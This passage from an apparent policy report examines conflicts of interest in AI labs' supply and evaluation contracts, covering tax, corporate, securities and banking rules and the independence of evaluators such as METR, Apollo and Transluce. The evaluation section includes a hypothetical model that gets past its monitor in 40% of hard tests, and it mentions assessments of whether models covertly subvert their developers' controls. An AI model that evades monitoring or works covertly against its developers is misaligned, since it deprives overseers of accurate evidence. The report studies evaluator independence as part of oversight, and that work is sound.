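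This expert compared the value of the capital invested in seven publicly traded companies with their yearly revenue, and applied a similar ratio to Sta-Home's revenue of about $45 million. The Tax Court lowered his ratio from 0.30 to 0.25, which put Sta-Home's invested capital at $11.3 million. After adding short-term liabilities, it valued the assets at $18.7 million, or $5.2 million more than the liabilities that the family's companies had assumed. A ratio of about 0.14 would have left no excess. The court did not explain why it chose 0.25.

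The Fifth Circuit rejected the whole comparison. Sta-Home got at least 95% of its revenue from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, compared with a national average of 38%. Medicare paid no more than Sta-Home's costs and refused about 0.7% of them, so Sta-Home lost more money as it treated more patients. Nearly all the companies in the comparison were profitable, and several sold services that Sta-Home didn't offer. The court held that adjusting the ratio could not make such different businesses comparable, and cancelled the tax.

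The family won without the presumption, because good evidence of value mattered more than an independent board. Sta-Home's directors were all Caraccis, so the board could not have passed the test for conflicts. The burden of proof still moved to the IRS, because the family had shown that the tax notices were arbitrary and wrong. The family also had two appraisals from the time of the deal, both showing that the liabilities exceeded the assets.

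An IRS engineer could easily repeat the expert's mistake with a compute contract. Suppose a nonprofit lab signs a ten-year contract for chips that only the supplier makes, and the engineer compares the price with that of one-year rentals of Nvidia chips, minus a rough discount. The supplier could cite *Caracci* and ask how the engineer arrived at the discount. A board that relied on the same comparison would be just as open to challenge, since it might never have qualified for the presumption.

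### Later cases, mostly about personal spending

The IRS has done better against insiders who used a charity's money or property as their own. Vincent Fumo, a Pennsylvania state senator, founded a neighbourhood charity and used it to obtain tools, household goods, vehicles and staff services. The U.S. Tax Court's *Vincent J. Fumo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) puts the section 4958 tax in dispute at about $142,000 for 2002 to 2004. Fumo had to pay excise tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Convicted State Senator Must Pay Excise Tax on Misused Funds* (2025), but the ruling came 21 years after the last of those transactions. The examiners had also relied heavily on evidence that the FBI collected for Fumo's criminal trial, and they would have no such help in an ordinary dispute over a price.

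The sums can be much smaller. Tax Notes' *'Honest Attorneys' Leader Nailed for Excess Benefit Transactions* reprints a Tax Court opinion about roughly $39,500 of excess benefits over three years. The first tax was $9,874, and the tax for not correcting the deals in time was $78,991, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Excess benefit taxes*. The leader, like most taxpayers, had to prove the IRS wrong.

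In *Gloria Ononuju v. Commissioner* (Lauber 2021), the Tax Court upheld the tax on another insider, the spouse of a doctor who had founded a tax-exempt clinic, but allowed her to correct the deals and have the tax cancelled.

These cases are a poor guide to supply contracts because it is fairly easy to show that a charity got nothing from buying its founder's household goods. In the chip case, the lab received the chips, so the dispute would be only about the last $10 million of the price.

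### How benchmarking can push pay up

Critics of the procedure argue that it raises pay, because few boards want to pay their president less than average. The college study partly supports them. The IRS engineers found that most of the pay they analysed was around the 75th percentile of similar colleges, and that pay at or above the 90th percentile was much more common than pay near the middle. But the IRS had picked these colleges for possible problems, so others may be more restrained.

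Suppose five similar colleges pay their presidents $400,000, $450,000, $500,000, $550,000 and $600,000. The boards of the three lowest-paying colleges each raise their president's salary to $550,000, matching the second-highest. The middle salary rises 10%, from $500,000 to $550,000, although nobody's job has changed. All three boards can show that they stayed within the range paid by similar colleges. The increases then stop unless the top-paying college raises its own president's pay to restore its lead.

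Compute prices should be less prone to this, because a lab gains no prestige from paying more than average for chips. New suppliers and cheaper chips can also bring prices down, whereas boards seldom cut a president's salary. The risk is that executives who own part of the supplier will get their lab to accept a price near the top of the range. If a survey then includes that contract, the next lab's board will see a higher market price.

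### Whether consultants and checklists replace judgment

Pay consultants are supposed to provide an outside check, but they may also want more work from the executives whose pay they assess, which gives them a reason not to tell the board that those executives are overpaid. In the college questionnaire, 21% of colleges had hired a pay consultant, and 37% of those bought other services from the same consultant.

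The hospital figures are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. Among the 20 hospitals examined for high pay, 65% had commissioned their own expert report, compared with 36% of the hospitals that answered the questionnaire. But larger hospitals generally used outside experts more, and the IRS upheld nearly all the pay it examined.

A related criticism is that directors stop thinking once they have a complete file. Some of the colleges' files support this, since their boards accepted pay studies that didn't explain why the other colleges were comparable. A complete file can also discourage the IRS from challenging the pay. In the hospital study, the IRS admitted that the reasonable-pay standard had "proved difficult" to administer.

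Congress had faced this problem before. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that certain deals between foundations and their founders or large donors once had to meet an arm's-length standard, which critics found subjective, hard to administer and inconsistently enforced. In 1969 Congress replaced that standard with the self-dealing taxes, which apply to most such deals even at a fair price.

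Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee in the mid-2000s, wanted to reform the requirements for the presumption, according to the American Hospital Association. A 2017 Senate tax bill would have gone further by taxing the nonprofit itself at 10% of the excess, unless it met minimum standards of due diligence or had other reasonable safeguards. In the chip case, a lab without either would have owed $1 million on top of its $10 million loss. The bill would also have weakened managers' protection when they rely on professional advice. Congress did not enact these changes.

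Defenders of the procedure can reply that it makes boards ask questions they once skipped. The best evidence is that the examined colleges, apparently out of habit, followed it even for executives' first contracts, which were already exempt from the tax. They also nearly always recorded their reasons before paying the executive, and executives almost always stayed out of discussions about their own pay.

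But neither study measured what the same boards did before the procedure existed. Boards may also have become more careful because their decisions were more visible. Starting with the 2008 tax year, nonprofits answered questions about their pay practices on their public annual return.

### From salaries to supply contracts

The hospital study includes a little evidence on deals like the chip rental. Of 468 hospitals, 303 had a business relationship with an officer, director, trustee or key employee apart from that person's job. More than 80% of hospitals with revenue above $250 million had one. Most commonly, the insider supplied goods, services or facilities, or the hospital did business with a company in which the insider was a partner or investor.

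The IRS found such relationships at eight of the 20 hospitals it examined. It reported no excess benefit in those it reviewed, but did not disclose how many it reviewed, how large they were or how it tested the prices. The hospitals met the presumption for pay, which does not show that their boards used the procedure for these purchases.

A compute contract suits the procedure better than a salary does in one respect, because a lab can ask several suppliers to bid for the same work. By contrast, only 9% of the hospitals used written job offers to set pay.

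However, a hospital can compare its chief executive's job with the same job at hundreds of other hospitals, and a mistake in setting the pay costs relatively little. The executives whose pay the IRS reviewed at the 20 hospitals earned a total of $51.3 million. A 10% overcharge on the $630.7 million rental of 10,000 accelerators would cost the lab $63 million.

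## Evaluation contracts, where a fair price does not ensure an honest result

A lab that overpays for chips loses money, and section 4958 exists to get that money back. An evaluation contract costs far less, and the main risk is usually that the evaluator will judge the lab too leniently because it wants the next contract, fears losing access, or has owners or close friends with something to gain. That would harm the people who rely on the finding, who had no part in the contract.

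### A market fee and a misleading report

Suppose a nonprofit lab wants to know whether its new model can get past the software that monitors it. Three outside evaluators quote between $1.8 million and $2.2 million, and a committee with no conflicts of interest hires one for $2 million. The evaluator runs 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones. The model gets past the monitor in four of the hard tests and none of the easy ones.

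An honest summary would state that the model beat the monitor in 40% of the hard tests. While the evaluator is writing the summary, the lab mentions a follow-up contract worth $6 million. The published summary contains only correct figures, but it gives the monitor's success rate as 96% and leaves the hard tests to an appendix.

If the evaluator would keep 30% of the follow-up fee as profit, and the gentler summary raises its chance of getting the contract from 40% to 80%, the change in wording raises the evaluator's expected profit by $720,000. Even if the evaluator were an insider, it would owe no tax, because the lab paid the market price for 100 tests and got 100 tests.

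A lab that pays nothing for an evaluation can't overpay, so there is no price to test. If the evaluator is a charity and the lab is its insider, the IRS might treat the free work as a benefit to the lab, but that has no bearing on whether the findings are honest. An unpaid evaluator can depend on the lab as much as a paid one does, because it can't publish anything without access to the lab's models, and the lab can withdraw that access without losing anything.

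### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

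A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

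The table compares three of these arrangements. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
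| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| What the lab can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
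| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can explain publicly how redactions affected their work. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it. These disclosures are valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less.

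METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

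OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that OpenAI still has to fix, but a long one could make a finding nearly useless, since the public would learn about the problem after the model was in wide use. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious limit, because Transluce will test at least one such model and a lab's most capable models are often unreleased. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

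Either lab can get rid of an evaluator without firing it. OpenAI, for example, can let the six weeks or four months run out. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, including a "silent exit option" that presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it.

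### The evaluators' money, owners and friends

METR depends on donations, but it has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could do without any one lab's goodwill. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. If the companies stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for them or do less research.

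Some donors have interests of their own. METR has received money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. A ban on donations from a lab's employees doesn't cover its investors. The link is weak, since METR has many other donors.

Personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

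Transluce, also a nonprofit, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team. This lets OpenAI screen for security risks and conflicts, but it could let OpenAI keep out someone it expects to be difficult.

Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including stress tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their developers' controls. That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but it may be reluctant to find that its earlier tests missed something. Apollo also offers monitoring software called Watcher, which gives it a reason to please labs that might buy the software and a reason to conclude that their existing monitoring is poor.

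Goodfire has the most direct financial ties. When it raised $50 million in April 2025, it named Anthropic among its investors. If Anthropic still holds those shares, OpenAI has let a company partly owned by a rival study its models. Goodfire could help Anthropic by being too harsh on OpenAI, though a small shareholder probably has little say in its findings. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. If an evaluator's owners hoped for such an offer, staying on good terms with the buyer would matter more to them than even a generous fee.

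Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on them. Accenture would earn less from that business if it found a serious problem that put customers off. Anthropic has written that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a firm can profit from a lab's success without owning any of its shares.

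### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over a lab's funding of an evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

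Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath didn't know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch kept some back. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems or solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time of the o3 announcement. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

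In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and the two tests covered different sets of problems.

Epoch AI's mistake was to accept a contract that hid OpenAI's role from the people writing the test. The complaint had nothing to do with the fee. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its clients. A committee at OpenAI could have compared the fee with consultants' rates, found it reasonable, and still approved the contract.

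Epoch has since committed to disclosing its research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its website lists three contracts with OpenAI, including an audit of the FrontierMath data in 2026, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It doesn't list the fees. The donations on the same page suggest that Epoch doesn't get most of its money from labs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations with published amounts. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains a little when the industry does well.

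### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best evidence that an evaluator with close ties can still be blunt. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe (METR 2026). METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

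Anthropic nonetheless gave METR more access in October. Five days after announcing this, Anthropic received another critical review from METR, this time of its argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples withheld from the public version, it also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

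So Anthropic did not punish METR for the May review, and METR did not soften its October review in return for access. That counts against the strongest version of Gyges's argument, which is that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, so its criticism didn't require the company to delay or withdraw anything. A harder test would come if, just before a major release, METR concluded that the risk was high.

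Anthropic's redactions also limit what others can learn from METR's work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced for the embedded team. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers.

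A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a plausible commercial reason for the secrecy, but an outsider can't tell whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

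### Which of the three requirements still help

Approval by people without a conflict is still useful, but the lab needs a wider definition of a conflict. The five grounds in the tax regulation wouldn't exclude a head of research who owns no part of the evaluator but badly wants to release the model it is testing. Anyone whose pay or project depends on the result should therefore be barred from choosing the evaluator, approving redactions or ending the contract.

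OpenAI's arrangement gives its Safety and Security Committee a limited role. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly if necessary. But by then OpenAI has approved Transluce's staff and agreed on the scope. The committee would have more influence if it chose the evaluators. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose them.

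Approving the work in advance can also prevent some kinds of bias. In the invented case, before anyone knew the results, the committee could have required the evaluator to report the hard tests separately. The evaluator could still have softened its language, but it would have had to put the 40% figure in the summary.

A price comparison can reveal a crude bribe. If other evaluators charge about $2 million and the lab pays $10 million, the extra money may be a reward for a favorable report. An unusually low fee also warrants questions, because the evaluator may expect to profit from other business with the lab. Between those extremes, the approvers would learn more from the evaluator's accounts than from rival quotes, because the accounts show how much it depends on the lab. A $2 million contract is half the income of an evaluator that takes in $4 million a year, but only 4% for one that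 takes in $50 million.

The written record helps most, provided it covers the evaluation as well as the fee. It should list the access the evaluator requested, what the lab refused, each redaction and its reason, and any changes the lab asked for in the draft. It should be complete before the lab relies on the result to release a model. Transluce has promised to publish much of this for its pilot, including which requests OpenAI approved or declined. In May, METR published both its original and its updated review of the report, with an appendix on the differences.

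### What financial auditors may not do

Accountants have faced this problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Both fees may have been normal. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the rules on auditors' independence much stricter. The table compares those rules and related SEC requirements with current practice in AI evaluation.

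| Rule for auditors of US public companies | Nearest practice in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| An independent audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | OpenAI approves the Transluce team, and a board committee can hear disputes |
| The auditor can't keep the client's books, design its financial systems or provide certain other services | Goodfire's findings help OpenAI's researchers improve its models |
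| The auditor can't own the client's shares, and the client can't invest directly in the auditor | Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't hold its equity |
| The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years | OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods |
| The fee can't depend on the findings | Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR takes no funding from AI companies |

The ban on certain services would probably rule out Goodfire as an independent auditor of the training methods it helps improve, since it would be judging its own advice. The ownership rule would stop it from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still owns shares in it. But the rule might not stop it from auditing OpenAI, because accountants' rules mainly cover ties to the client rather than to its rivals. An AI lab would need to add a rule about auditors in which its rivals own stakes.

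Rotation matters less for now. METR became a separate organisation only in December 2023, and its team has been inside Anthropic for less than two months. A five-year limit would have no effect until 2031. For rotation to help, a lab would have to move individual evaluators after perhaps a year or two, and they would lose some of their knowledge of its systems each time.

The rule on fees also needs a broad reading. A lab could promise a fixed fee and still make clear that a favourable report will lead to more work, as in the invented case. Accountants have the same problem, and their international ethics code deals with it partly by requiring extra safeguards when one major client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. Free computing and access should count towards a similar threshold for AI evaluators, although someone would have to value them.

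An experiment in India suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor greatly affects how honestly the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change helped, because it made several at once, but it is better evidence than anyone has for AI evaluators.

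Several recent proposals would bring AI evaluation closer to auditing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how outside reviewers could check whether a company follows its own safety policy, with options ranging from minimal to comprehensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, rising from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models look much closer to the lowest level.

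Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, thinks much of this discussion is premature. An accountant can check a company's figures against settled standards, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This makes independence more important, because two honest experts could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and outsiders would struggle to tell an honest judgment from a biased one. It also means that even a perfectly independent evaluator could be wrong.

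### The small pool of experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. METR's website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leadership. If a ban on close friendships and past employment at a lab excluded a third of them, 18 would remain, and the team at Anthropic alone would need six of them. The excluded people might well be the ones who knew most about how labs train and monitor their models. A large accounting firm can replace a conflicted partner with someone equally qualified from another office, but an AI evaluator often can't.

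This is a good argument against applying every accounting rule at once, but a much weaker one against the rules on financial ties, which would mostly exclude particular deals rather than people. METR operates without funding from AI companies, and hardly any evaluator needs shares in a lab to understand its models.

For personal ties, a lab could apply the test to each person and each assignment, as the tax regulation does for directors and contracts. Someone who used to live with an Anthropic researcher could work on OpenAI's models instead. If the only available expert on a method has a tie to the lab, that person could explain the method to the evaluation team without deciding what the report concludes. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports modelling the field on larger, well-established industries. Those industries had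 to train enough auditors before they could be very strict about who qualified. Labs could speed up that training by paying into a common fund that trains and assigns evaluators, so that no evaluator owes their job to the lab they are testing.

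## Other rules for affiliate contracts and ways to make the procedure binding

Section 4958 doesn't cover most AI labs, but other rules apply to some of their deals with insiders and large shareholders. Delaware company law sets out how directors can approve such deals, the SEC requires public companies to disclose them, and Nasdaq requires independent directors to review them. None of these rules requires a lab to find out what another supplier would charge, which is the most useful part of the nonprofit procedure. Federal banking law does require market terms for banks' deals with their affiliates, and it limits the size of some of those deals.

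### Delaware's safe harbour for conflicted deals

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law applies to both. It sets out procedures, known as safe harbours, for approving a deal in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If the company follows one of these procedures, a court can't cancel the deal or award damages because of that interest. The section doesn't apply to SpaceX and Tesla because both moved their incorporation to Texas in 2024.

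Section 144 applies to many more deals than section 4958 does. It covers a lab's deal with any company in which a lab director or officer has a financial interest, so it doesn't matter whether Altman owns 26% of Helion or a third. It also covers deals made by the lab's subsidiaries, some of which the tax definition of control may miss.

A company usually gets the protection through a vote of its disinterested directors, who have no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who does. A majority of them must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. These directors must know the important facts, including what the conflicted person did to propose or negotiate the deal. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. A company can also get the protection through an informed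 vote of disinterested shareholders or by proof that the deal was fair.

Section 144 is stricter in one respect than the nonprofit procedure, which lets a chief executive shape the deal without the record showing it. Under section 144, directors' votes wouldn't give them the protection if they didn't know about the chief executive's role.

Section 144 is much weaker on price than section 4958. Suppose the lab in the chip case is a Delaware corporation with five directors, one of whom is the chief executive who owns 40% of the supplier. The other four know about the stake and the negotiations, and three of them vote in good faith to pay $110 million. A shareholder later learns that the same chips were available for $100 million. To recover the $10 million, the shareholder would have to show that the directors were grossly negligent, and failing to call one more supplier probably isn't gross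 negligence. Under section 4958, the IRS could use the $100 million quote to rebut the presumption. Section 144 would also have allowed the chief executive to stay for the debate and vote.

Under Delaware law, a benefit that all shareholders receive is not a material interest. A director with a large stake in the lab therefore counts as disinterested even when a supplier overpays for the lab's shares and recovers the money through an expensive contract.

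The legislature wrote most of these provisions in March 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state. The law followed decisions such as *In re Match Group*, which had made controlling shareholders' deals harder to defend. After that case, a controlling shareholder needed both an independent committee and a vote of the other shareholders to avoid full court review of the deal's fairness. Now either one is enough, except when the controller takes the company private.

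A shareholder then challenged the new law as unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, unanimously according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). The court held that the safe harbours did not unlawfully take power from the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out both questions). A lab's directors can now rely on section 144 with some confidence, so they have less reason to adopt a more demanding procedure.

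The 2025 law also defines a controlling shareholder as one that has a majority of the votes for directors, can choose most of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority owner. The OpenAI Foundation meets this test because it chooses nearly all of OpenAI Group's directors. Microsoft has about 27% of the company, which is below the one-third threshold.

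### What the SEC and Nasdaq require

Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the day after the SEC declared their registration effective, according to Anthropic (2026). The company now has to follow the SEC's disclosure rules and Nasdaq's standards.

Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K covers deals worth more than $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and close relatives of any of these people. The company must name the related person and give the value of the deal. It must also describe its policy for reviewing such deals and identify any that were not reviewed under it.

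Item 404 requires disclosure but not approval, and it sets no standard for the price. If a lab hid a deal it should have reported, the SEC could take action and investors could sue.

Two exceptions to Item 404's reporting requirement matter for AI labs. First, a related person generally has no reportable interest in a supplier if their only connection to it is a board seat, or if their only connection is shares and all the lab's related persons together own less than 10% of the supplier. If Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo together own 8% of Cerebras, and no other related person owns any, OpenAI might never have to report the $20 billion contract under Item 404. It would have to report payments to Helion, because Altman alone owns well over 10% of that company. The second exception covers prices set by competitive bidding, so a lab that invites bids gets better evidence that the price is reasonable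 and may have less to disclose.

Nasdaq Rule 5630 requires listed companies to have the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest. But the rule requires only "appropriate" review and doesn't mention comparable prices. Nasdaq can reprimand or delist a company that ignores the rule.

*S-1/A-3*, Anthropic's amended share filing of November 17, describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, or to have independent directors set executives' pay and choose board candidates. The company must still have an independent audit committee and review related-party transactions. But a newly listed company can take up to a year to make its audit committee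 fully independent, and labs may sign many compute contracts in that time.

A Nasdaq listing also makes a director's independence harder to challenge in Delaware. If the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence standards, section 144 presumes that the director is disinterested, and a shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to show otherwise. Those standards mostly concern ties to the lab, so the presumption can protect a director who owns a large part of the supplier. The shareholder could use that stake to rebut the presumption, but would first have to learn of it.

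Under one of Nasdaq's tests, a supplier's executive can't be an independent director of the lab if the lab's payments exceed 5% of the supplier's revenue. By Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, Anthropic's yearly commitments come to 4.1% of revenue at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon, so an executive of any of the three could pass this part of the test. But the test also counts payments from the supplier to the lab, and these companies pass on a great deal of revenue to Anthropic from customers who buy Claude through their clouds.

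### The limits on banks

Congress wrote much stricter rules for banks, because depositors and the public insurance fund may bear the loss if a bank's owners take its money for themselves. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act cover a bank's dealings with its affiliates, which are mainly companies that control the bank or are controlled by the same owner. A company with at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares counts as controlling it.

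Section 23A limits how much a bank can lend to its affiliates or spend buying their assets. The total can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital for one affiliate or 20% for all of them. A bank with $10 billion of capital could lend at most $1 billion to its parent company, and the parent would have to put up collateral. Ordinary fees for services don't count towards the cap. A similar rule for labs and their suppliers would limit deals like OpenAI's $1 billion loan to Cerebras.

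Section 23B does cover those fees. The terms must be at least as good for the bank as those of comparable deals with outsiders. If there are no comparable deals, they must be terms that the bank would offer an outsider in good faith. If the lab in the chip case were a bank and the supplier its affiliate, paying $110 million for chips worth $100 million would violate the section even if every unconflicted director had approved it. Careful approval would help the bank show that the price met the standard but wouldn't create a presumption that it did.

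These rules work partly because examiners regularly inspect banks' books, whereas the IRS examines few nonprofits. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators can order a bank to stop a deal and impose fines that grow each day.

The table compares these rules with section 4958.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who approves | Standard | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4958 | A covered nonprofit gives an insider excess value | People without a conflict, if the nonprofit wants the presumption | Fair market value | The insider repays the excess and owes a 25% tax |
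| Delaware section 144 | A director, officer or controlling shareholder has an interest | Disinterested directors or shareholders | Good faith and no gross negligence, or else fairness | A court can cancel the deal or award damages if it was unfair |
| SEC Item 404 | A related person has a material interest in a deal above $120,000 | Nobody | Accurate disclosure | SEC action or investor lawsuits |
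| Nasdaq Rule 5630 | Item 404 covers the deal | Audit committee or another independent body reviews it | "Appropriate" review | Reprimand or delisting |
| Section 23A | A bank lends to an affiliate or buys its assets | No special approval | 10% of capital for one affiliate, 20% for all | Orders and fines |
| Section 23B | A bank pays an affiliate or makes certain other deals with one | No special approval | Market terms | Orders and fines |

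### Suppliers that own shares but have no votes

At the offering price of $83, Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both stakes consist entirely of non-voting Class N shares, which generally become voting shares only when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

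This takes both companies outside Item 404. Cape Fear Advisors says Anthropic's largest relationships are outside "the sections built to show related parties." The 5% threshold counts only voting securities, which SEC rules define as those whose holders can currently vote for directors. Amazon could own 40% of Anthropic in Class N shares and still not be a related person. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no money at stake, but it is a related person because it holds all of a class of voting shares.

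Because Nasdaq borrows the SEC's definition, its rule would require Anthropic's audit committee to review a $200,000 purchase from a director's family business but not the $110 billion commitment to Amazon. Anthropic's own review policy could go further, but these policies commonly follow the SEC's definition too. If Anthropic's does, it doesn't cover the Amazon contracts either.

The lack of votes makes less difference under the other rules. If Amazon converted all its notes into shares, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Even if all those shares could vote, Amazon would hold less than the one-third of votes that Delaware requires and the 25% in the banking rules. In deciding who controls a bank, the Federal Reserve also presumes that an investor has control if it holds at least a third of a company's total equity, voting or not, but Amazon would be below that threshold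 too.

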